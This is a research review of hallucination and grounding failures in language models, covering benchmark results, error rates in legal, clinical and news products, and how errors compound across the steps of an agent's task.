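(Scores out of 100 from He and colleagues, combining the share of claims that the list supports with the share of the list that the answer covers.)

This is strong evidence that memory interferes with long answers, though Claude scored as it did because it consistently refused to write the false biographies.

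When a supplied text contradicts what newer models learned in training, their short answers usually follow the text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had first answered from memory in the same conversation, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models gave the false answer less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. A user who asks a question before uploading a document may therefore get an answer less faithful to the document than a user who uploads it first.

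Whether the model's memory is right also matters. In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o kept its own answer 32.7% of the time when that answer was right and the source was wrong, but only 4.1% of the time when the source was right and its own answer was wrong. Any departure from the source counts as a grounding failure, even though many of these departures would have helped the user. Most real documents are accurate and agree with what the model knows, so outright conflict probably explains only a small share of the failures on a test like FACTS Grounding.

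Models probably fill gaps in a source more often than they contradict it, but fewer experiments isolate gap-filling. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, took questions about scientific papers and deleted the passage that each answer depended on. A small model, Qwen3-4B, correctly declined to answer only 22.0% of the time. The test doesn't show whether its other answers came from memory, the rest of the paper or guessing.

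### Long inputs

A model can also fail because the relevant sentence is buried in a long document. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on questions about documents and counted fabricated answers. At 32,000 tokens, the shortest length tested, only seven models fabricated answers less than 10% of the time, even at their best settings. Most models fabricated more often as length increased, and GLM 4.7's rate rose from 16.3% to 46.7%. Model size was a poor predictor of fabrication. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fabricated answers more often (49.5%) than the 8-billion-parameter version (40.0%).

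Models may make unsupported statements even when they can find the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models got worse at mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence was placed right before the question, where it would be hard to overlook. Asking the model to recite the evidence before answering helped, since it turned a long task into a short one.

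That experiment measured correct answers, not grounding, so it shows only that length by itself makes models worse at using information they have found. The effect matters to anyone who uploads a 200-page contract, but it can't explain much of the failure rate on FACTS Grounding, where the average document is about four pages long.

### Combining passages and dropping qualifications

An answer can also be wrong even when every passage it draws on is accurate. Suppose one clause of a lease sets a notice period of two months, and another says that notice can't expire in the first year. A model that reads both might still tell the tenant that she can leave after two months.

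The evidence that combining passages causes errors is weaker. The relabelled RAGTruth answers contain errors in logic and inferences stated as fact, but the labels don't show whether the need to combine passages caused them. *From Single to Multi* (2024) varied the number of documents a model had to summarise together from two to ten. But adding documents also makes the input longer, which by itself makes answers worse. A cleaner test would keep the input the same and change only how many passages the answer needs.

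Overgeneralisation is much better documented. A trial might find that a drug reduced pain in 60 adults over eight weeks, and a summary might report only that the drug reduces pain. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

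These errors are easy to miss because each word in the summary has some basis in the source, and they were the most common kind that RAGTruth's first annotators overlooked. They can also matter, for example if the 60 adults were all under 40 and the patient is 80.

Why models drop qualifications is less clear. A summary has to leave something out, and qualifications are easy to cut. Models may also have learned to do this from press releases and news stories. We can't determine which explanation is right by comparing summaries with their sources.

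### Longer answers

Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, and the error rate per claim may also rise. When Zhao and colleagues asked for descriptions of facts instead of biographies, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500 words.

If each 100 words contain ten claims and errors are independent, about 83% of the 100-word answers would be free of errors at 98.1% precision. At the same precision, 38% of the 500-word answers would be free of errors, and at 96.9% precision, 21% would be. Most of the fall from 83% to 21% comes from the larger number of claims, and the rest comes from the drop in precision.

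Results from He and colleagues' experiments with supplied statements are consistent with this. When GPT-4o could choose which statements to use, 84.0% of its 20-to-25-word news summaries were perfect, compared with 51.3% of its answers to requests from FACTS Grounding. The source lists were also twice as long for the FACTS requests, so the two tasks differ in more than answer length.

### Do source-only tests measure obedience?

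Fan and colleagues' objection about instruction-following applies most clearly when a model adds a true and useful fact from outside the document. The model has failed to follow the instruction to use only the document, but it hasn't made anything up.

There is good evidence that following instructions matters. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same questions and false sentences with two different instructions. The models followed the document almost 100% of the time when told to answer only from it, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Claude 3.5's score of 1.0 on the swapped biographies is even clearer evidence, because it got that score by refusing to write falsehoods.

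Many professionals need a model to keep to the supplied text in this way, because a solicitor, for example, can't tell a contract's own terms from ones the model drew from its training data without rereading the contract. The test is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a tool suits such work, but a low score doesn't show that the model tends to invent things.

Fact-checking the statements that fail a grounding test would help show why models make them. If nearly all were true, the failures would mostly come from not following the instruction to use only the source document, whereas many false statements would mean the model was making things up. FACTS Grounding gives each answer a single verdict, so its scores can't distinguish between these causes.

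Sticking strictly to a document can also do harm when the document is wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that blindly enforcing adherence to a source can be as harmful as trusting only the model's memory. If the paracetamol source had the 6-gram misprint, the most useful answer would report that figure and warn that the usual limit is 4 grams. A strict source-only judge could fail that answer because of the warning, even though the warning might prevent an overdose.

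### Why newer models don't always score higher

Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on version 2 of FACTS Grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5. Some of these drops may come from the judges, whose error rates seem to differ between models. But the study of scientific summaries found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, so the decline isn't limited to one benchmark.

One explanation is that training a model to give better answers can weaken its reliance on the source. Xu and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers while a larger model corrects them. They then edited one key fact in each paper so that the paper supported a different answer, and asked the question again.

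| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, original papers | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct answers, edited papers | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Kept the original answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% |
| Claims that the source supports | 69.8% | 57.0% |
| Correctly declined when the evidence was missing | 22.0% | 14.4% |

(The third row covers only questions that the model got right on the original paper.)

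Training made the model better at answering questions, but also more likely to keep the old answer when the paper contradicted it. This tendency grew by about 20 percentage points on the questions where the untrained model was already most likely to give that answer without seeing the paper, and by only about 5 points where it was least likely to. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the change, because a real paper usually supports the answer the model would give without it.

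The trade-off can be avoided. When the larger model also received the exact passage that contained the answer, the trained model got 60.6% right on the original papers and kept the old answer after only 14.8% of the edits. This establishes the effect, and a way to avoid it, for one training method and a very small model. Something similar may have happened to Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1, but that is conjecture, and outsiders can't easily test it because the developers don't publish enough detail about their training methods.

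There is only weak evidence that reasoning before answering also leads to unsupported statements, although OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did badly on FACTS Grounding. He et al. found that reasoning models with 32 billion parameters did about as well as ordinary models with 8 billion, which suggests that reasoning doesn't help much. But they also ran hybrid models with reasoning switched on and off, and these did consistently better with it on. This comparison is fairer because everything else about the model stays the same. If o3's training made it worse at keeping to a document, the cause may be what the training rewarded rather than the reasoning.

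### Whether perfect grounding is impossible

Several papers argue that hallucination is unavoidable. The strongest claim comes from a 2024 proof, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises as showing that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility theorem and describes an earlier argument that reduces detecting hallucinations to the halting problem, which no program can solve.

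Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. The proofs can still be correct, because they are about systems that have to answer every question.

Copying the source is an even simpler counterexample for grounded answers. When He and colleagues joined the supplied statements together and submitted the result as the answer, it got a perfect score for grounding. But a judge model that rated how well answers followed the request gave it 2.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. So none of these arguments rules out perfect grounding, but nobody has yet shown how to achieve it in an answer that also explains, condenses and combines what the source says.

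## Error rates observed in legal, medical and news products

Lawyers, doctors and people following the news mostly use products that combine a model with a search engine or database, and sometimes a checking step. These additions can prevent errors or introduce them, so a benchmark score for the underlying model doesn't measure how often the product is wrong. Several groups have had professionals grade such products by hand. Each group defined errors differently, and most of the products have changed since.

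### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated US legal research. Both added language models to their databases, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025).

The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them in advance, so that they could not be accused of choosing ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 depended on a particular court or date. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers entered the questions into three products. Two of them, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search cases and statutes. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, searches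 only guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Because this definition of hallucination covers truth as well as grounding, it includes cases where a tool retrieves an overruled case and reports it faithfully. In that respect it is stricter than the definition FACTS Grounding uses.

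| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% | 175 words |

(Figures from Magesh and colleagues, except the fifth column, which follows from the third and fourth. The lengths exclude refusals.)

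Ask Practical Law AI had a hallucination rate similar to Lexis+ AI's because it left most questions without a complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong nearly half the time, so the hallucination rate alone makes it look safer than it is.

Westlaw also wrote longer answers than Lexis+ AI. If errors were independent and Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. Length therefore explains a little under half of the gap between their hallucination rates.

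The products also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues found that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, reliance on an authority that didn't apply, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong court, to 38%, and reasoning errors to 28%. These shares overlap because an answer can have several causes. For Westlaw, reasoning errors contributed to 61% and poor retrieval to 20%. Multiplying the reasoning shares by the hallucination rates suggests that about 5% of all Lexis+ AI answers and about 20% of Westlaw's contained hallucinations involving reasoning errors. A test that supplies the right document would therefore miss most of Lexis+ AI's failures.

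When asked for the meaning of the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI answered from a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Westlaw more often found a relevant case but misinterpreted it. It said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant. In another answer, it said a California court had found a ban on opening a grocery store potentially unenforceable, when the court had held the opposite.

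An error like the last one would matter to a client who wanted to open a shop. But Magesh and colleagues didn't grade errors by severity, and they acknowledge that an overruled case can still be a useful place to start reading. They also deliberately chose hard questions and say their rates don't estimate how often lawyers' everyday queries go wrong.

### Newer legal tests, with lawyers for comparison

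LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that these results predate both companies' newer products, Protégé from LexisNexis (January 2025) and CoCounsel from Westlaw (August 2025). No one has published a test of these products on the same 202 questions, but two later studies tested legal products on other tasks.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that survey the law of all 50 states at once on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. The answer key came from the US Department of Labor, whose lawyers spend more than six months compiling the rules. Lexis+ AI, using its Protégé tool, was right 64% of the time and Westlaw 58%. According to the paper's figures, answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

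The two products erred in opposite directions. Westlaw found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws. A lawyer who used it to list the states with a certain rule would have received a list missing most of them, with no sign that it was incomplete. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query may have hurt its results, because it forced the researchers to leave out most of the background they gave the other tools.

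A tool built by some of the same researchers, STARA, scored 83%. The researchers found that many of its apparent errors were laws the government's lawyers had overlooked. Correcting the answer key, which came from the lawyers' compilation, raised STARA's score to 92%. The compilation must therefore have been wrong on roughly 9% of the questions, or about 150 of them, compared with 8% for STARA after the correction. The comparison is fairly direct because people and software answered the same questions, but it relies on the judgment of researchers with a stake in STARA, who looked for mistakes in the key mainly where STARA disagreed with it.

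The researchers lacked the resources to correct the commercial products' scores in the same way. If STARA found all the omissions, the correction could raise Westlaw's accuracy to about 67% at most. It might lower the score of Lexis+ AI, which mostly answered no.

The other study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), reported better results for the products. It put 200 research questions from large law firms to three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to practising lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy in July 2025, and ChatGPT did as well as the specialised ones. The lawyers scored 71%, according to Xira.

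The questions and graders were the same for everyone, but the conditions suited software better. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, and the lawyers lost marks for short answers that omitted parts of the model answer. Vals AI notes that the lawyers scored zero less often than the products did. The scores allow partial credit, so 80% accuracy doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The study still suggests that an unaided lawyer is a weaker standard than the tools' critics sometimes assume.

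The one clear advantage of specialised products over ChatGPT was a score six points higher for citing valid, relevant authorities, which lawyers need to check an answer. Most participants did worse on questions spanning several jurisdictions, by 14 points on average, which fits with the poor results on the 50-state surveys.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Users of the specialised products still report subtler errors. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite real cases that don't support the stated principle.

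### AI-written clinical notes and discharge summaries

Doctors increasingly use software that transcribes consultations and drafts the notes. This task is closer than legal research to what FACTS Grounding tests, because the transcript contains nearly everything the note needs and the software doesn't have to retrieve anything. A note can fail by adding something the patient never said or by omitting something important, and only a reader who has the transcript will notice the omission.

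*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) counted both. Clinicians checked 450 notes that versions of a GPT-4 system had written from consultation transcripts. They marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Error rate | Major errors | Major errors per note |
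|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences in the notes | 12,999 | 191 | 1.47% | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omitted sentences from the transcripts | 49,590 | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 | 0.64 |

(The last column divides the major errors by 450 notes.)

The hallucinations were more likely than the omissions to be major, but the omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Most of the benchmarks described so far would not detect omissions. A hospital that chose its software by FACTS Grounding score would be screening for hallucinations, the less common of the two dangers.

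The rates are averages over 18 experimental set-ups, some of which did much better than others. The researchers reduced major errors by refining the prompts. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells this kind of software. Current products use newer models and may well do better.

*Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) provides the best evidence for a comparison with doctors. For 100 hospital stays, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary from the patient's records. Physicians compared it with the version the patient's own doctor had written, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' averaged 1.82. The reviewers rated the two about equal in overall quality and had no clear preference between them.

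Individual errors were about as harmful in the model's summaries as in the doctors'. Because the model made more of them, its summaries scored higher for potential harm, at 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the doctors', though both scores are low on a scale that runs to 7. The comparison is about as fair as such a study can be, because it used the same patients and blinded reviewers. It also shows that doctors don't meet a standard of zero errors either, though in 2024 they still did better than the model.

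### Assistants' answers about the news

A news assistant has to find recent reports and tell good sources from bad ones. The largest study of how well assistants do this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the accompanying EBU and BBC toolkit.

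The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI-generated answers. This figure includes problems other than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant flaws in 31% of answers, for instance when the assistant attributed an incorrect claim to a broadcaster. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

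Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the sample, the other three averaged about 35%.

The study repeated an earlier one, which is rare in this field. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded answers to 100 questions about the news, and The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports significant issues in 51% of the answers. ASIS International reports a comparable figure of 37% for the later round. That is a substantial improvement in about half a year, although the graders may have changed their standards. They also had an interest in the outcome, since the assistants compete with broadcasters for the same audience and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. This could have made them judge how answers credited their own reporting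 more harshly than factual details such as dates.

Later tests by other groups found large differences between products. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude's error rate was high even though it had the best sources of the four. Similarly, the models in HalluHard attached unsupported claims to real papers.

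Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes the same study, which used more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The researchers also found that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, but because that figure combines different kinds of fault, it is of little use for judging how common any one of them was.

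Some news tests use only questions likely to mislead a chatbot. In January 2026, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims spreading online for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. With only ten claims, the choice of claims could change the result considerably. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. For someone who would otherwise use a search engine, this comparison is more useful than one with a perfect answer.

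For *Accuracy Matters*, Maier (2005) sent local stories from 14 American newspapers to people named in them, who found at least one error in 61% of the stories. This is higher than any factual error rate above, but the rates are not directly comparable because those people knew the facts at first hand and their complaints included matters of judgment, such as exaggeration or missing context. A journalist who checks a chatbot's answer against published reports will miss any error that also appears in the reports.

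### Answers that change from one day to the next

Most of these studies put each question to a product on only one or a few occasions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test how much answers vary with the day a question is asked. In August 2026 it reported that several models had given misinformation about fake images and false claims, in some cases after the charity had published a correction (Full Fact, 2026). The charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* counts dozens of major errors in that trial.

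The charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report on the results, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several gave the rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Studies of scientific summaries also found this kind of lost qualification. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

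Such changes make a one-day test hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot answers each of the 22 questions wrongly one day in ten, at random. Someone testing it on a single day would find about two wrong answers and might conclude that it answers the other 20 reliably. Over ten weeks, it would almost certainly get every question wrong at least once. The error rate per answer is about 10% whether the errors are random or always fall on the same two questions, but a company can't eliminate random errors by fixing two questions. It would also be unwise to approve a product for a task because it once answered a set of trial questions correctly.

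### Why field rates differ from benchmark scores

AI-written clinical notes had unsupported content in 1.47% of sentences, while HalluHard found that about 30% of claims failed even for the best model with search. Older models wrote the notes, so the gap must come from the task and the scoring. Writing up a conversation from its transcript doesn't require search, citations or obscure knowledge.

A doctor signs whole notes, so the rate per note is the relevant one. The notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucinated sentence. That is no better than the 31% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers that failed version 2 of FACTS Grounding.

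Retrieval adds errors that a source-only test misses, as the results for Lexis+ AI show. Legal and news products will therefore tend to do worse than such a test suggests, especially where the rules change often or vary from place to place.

HalluHard took most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues, but its error rates can't be compared directly with theirs because it measures the share of claims with errors rather than the share of answers. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a rate of 33.0% on HalluHard's legal conversations, the same as Westlaw's in 2024, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show a lack of progress since then.

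People also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled studies that had checked references in medical papers against the works cited, and found that about 17% of the quotations were inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.5 with search did worse on HalluHard, where 29.5% of its research claims failed the content check. The gap would probably be smaller under equal conditions, because scientists choose what to cite, can read the whole paper and have reviewers.

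### How many of the errors are material

Three of these studies separate serious errors from trivial ones, which allows a rough estimate of how many errors would affect a decision.

| What the graders checked | Any error | Serious error | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences in AI-written clinical notes | 1.47% of sentences | 0.65% | 44% |
| Omissions from AI-written clinical notes | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 0.58% | 17% |
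| Assistants' answers about the news | 81% of answers | 45% | 56% |
| Quotations in medical papers, written by people | 17% of quotations | 8% | 47% |

(Figures from Asgari and colleagues, ASIS International, EBU and BBC, and Baethge and Jergas.)

Roughly half of the stated errors were serious in all three fields, including the one where people wrote the text. This similarity may be partly coincidence, because the fields defined serious errors differently. A clinician judged whether an error could change the patient's care, whereas a journalist could rate a missing source link as significant even if every fact in the answer was right. The news figures also count answers rather than individual errors, and an answer with several problems is more likely to include a serious one.

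By this estimate, 84 unsupported sentences in 450 clinical notes could have affected a patient's care, which is too many to dismiss as pedantry. They were about half of the unsupported sentences, though, so treating every one as dangerous would overstate the risk by about a factor of two. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for legal research tools.

### What the field studies leave out

Products change faster than researchers can test them. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study, and LexisNexis released a second generation of the tool shortly afterwards. The journal version of their paper appeared a year after the tests. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI come out slowly and each measure a different task. Readers therefore shouldn't treat 33% in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 42% in 2026 as a trend. The BBC's two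 rounds are the main exception, and in October 2025 EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the work on a rolling basis.

Vendors can also limit which results the public sees. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's AI tool three times and granted it only after they had released their first results. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing from the report, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Companies are more likely to withdraw bad results than good ones, so the published scores probably overstate the industry's performance. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

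A study can count only the errors that its graders notice. When a fourth person regraded 48 of the legal answers using the written rules, the verdict differed in about 15% of cases. Reports of errors from everyday use are far less complete. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Opposing lawyers have every reason to check the citations in a brief, but a tenant who receives a wrong summary of her lease has no opponent checking it, and neither she nor the vendor may ever learn of the mistake. A vendor's low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence that its product is accurate, especially for omissions, because users can't see what was left out.

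## What an error rate implies for unsupervised and agentic use

If an insurer used Gemini 3 Pro to summarise 10,000 claim files a month, the number of dangerous summaries could be far from the 3,100 implied by the model's 31% failure rate on version 2 of FACTS Grounding. Some of those failures are harmless additions or judging errors, and few of the benchmark's prompts resemble a file of repair invoices and witness statements.

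The estimate could also be too low, because the judges miss some ungrounded answers and barely penalise omissions. The insurer can't correct for all of this by calculation, so its staff would have to compare a sample of summaries with the files and count the errors that would have changed a payment.

### From an error rate to a cost

With that count, the insurer can scale up the earlier formula for the harm per answer to a month's work:

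(number of summaries) × (rate of material error) × (chance that nobody notices in time) × (average cost of an error).

Suppose the sample shows material errors in 5% of summaries, which means 500 faulty summaries a month. If staff settle claims from the summaries alone, they will notice almost none of these errors in time, and at an average of £200 each the errors will cost £100,000 a month. The 5% and the £200 are invented, so it helps to check how much the total depends on each assumption.

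| Assumptions | Unnoticed material errors a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% material, none noticed, £200 each | 500 | £100,000 |
| Material errors in 1% of summaries | 100 | £20,000 |
| Material errors in 15% of summaries | 1,500 | £300,000 |
| Staff notice 80% of the errors | 100 | £20,000 |
| One error in 500 costs £500,000 | 500 | about £600,000 |

(Each row after the first changes one assumption. A rate of 15% is roughly what the insurer would see if 31% of summaries failed and half of the failures were material.)

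The chance that anyone notices an error depends partly on whom it hurts. A policyholder whose claim is wrongly refused may well complain, but one who receives £2,000 too much probably won't. An insurer that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore find mostly underpayments.

The last row shows that an average cost can hide a few catastrophic failures among many benign ones, a pattern that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes as common among agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define an agent's safety as one minus the product of the probability that it breaks a rule and the expected severity when it does. They leave this number out of their overall reliability score because an average would make an agent that causes a disaster 1% of the time look fine. The insurer therefore has reason to check a larger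 share of the large claims than of the small ones.

The insurer should also compare this figure with the error rate of the clerks who used to write the summaries. If the clerks made material errors in 3% of summaries, the model adds 200 errors a month, not 500. The insurer would need to measure the clerks' errors in the same way, which few organisations do before they replace a process.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should be. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers review their suggestions before using them. When a customer-service agent issues a refund, no one checks the decision before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

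### Errors over many steps

Now suppose that the insurer replaces its summariser with an agent that settles claims. The agent notes the date of the loss, finds the policy in force on that date, checks the exclusions, calculates the payment and instructs the bank. If it gets the date wrong, it will retrieve the wrong year's policy and may then apply it without further error. Every later step is grounded in the information the agent had, so a judge that compares the final letter with the agent's notes would find nothing wrong.

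If each step succeeds with probability *r*, steps fail independently, and a single error ruins the task, then the chance of completing *k* steps is *r*^*k*. The same formula applies to the claims in a long answer. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it has about an even chance of completing 693 steps without one.

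| Lasting errors per step | Steps at 99% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,054 | 6,931 |

(The number of steps an agent can complete with the given chance of no lasting error, if errors are independent.)

If settling a claim takes 100 steps, an insurer that wants 99% of its claims settled correctly can tolerate one lasting error per 10,000 steps. The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps but lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

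### Whether the error rate per step is constant

Sinha and colleagues derived their version of the formula under the same assumptions and then tested whether models fit them. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than 15 turns before its chance of having made no errors fell below half. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the error rate wasn't constant.

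To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. With an error-free history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate the effect, but deleting the history helped.

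Models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Qwen3's reasoning versions were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Since most agents now run on reasoning models, self-conditioning is probably a smaller danger than it was, at least where the agent can work out a step from scratch. The claims agent can't always do that, because once it has recorded the wrong date of loss, later steps depend on that record.

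Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one lasting error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. All three are 2025 models, and adding numbers from a list is much easier than reading a claim file, so these rates are better evidence of what is possible than of what an insurer should expect.

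### Task lengths and half-lives

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures tasks by how long they take a person. The best model it tested in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 15 minutes. The 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and METR's 50% length is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.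 The 80% length should be 0.32 times the half-life, which is 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and not far from the 15 minutes METR measured. The 99% length should be about a seventieth of the half-life, or less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had added a parameter *k* for how the risk changes with time, where 1 means constant risk and anything lower means falling risk. Every model came out below 1, mostly near 0.6, and humans came out at about 0.37. The choice makes a large difference away from the 50% mark. For an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, the two assumptions give these success rates:

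| Human time for the task | Constant risk | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

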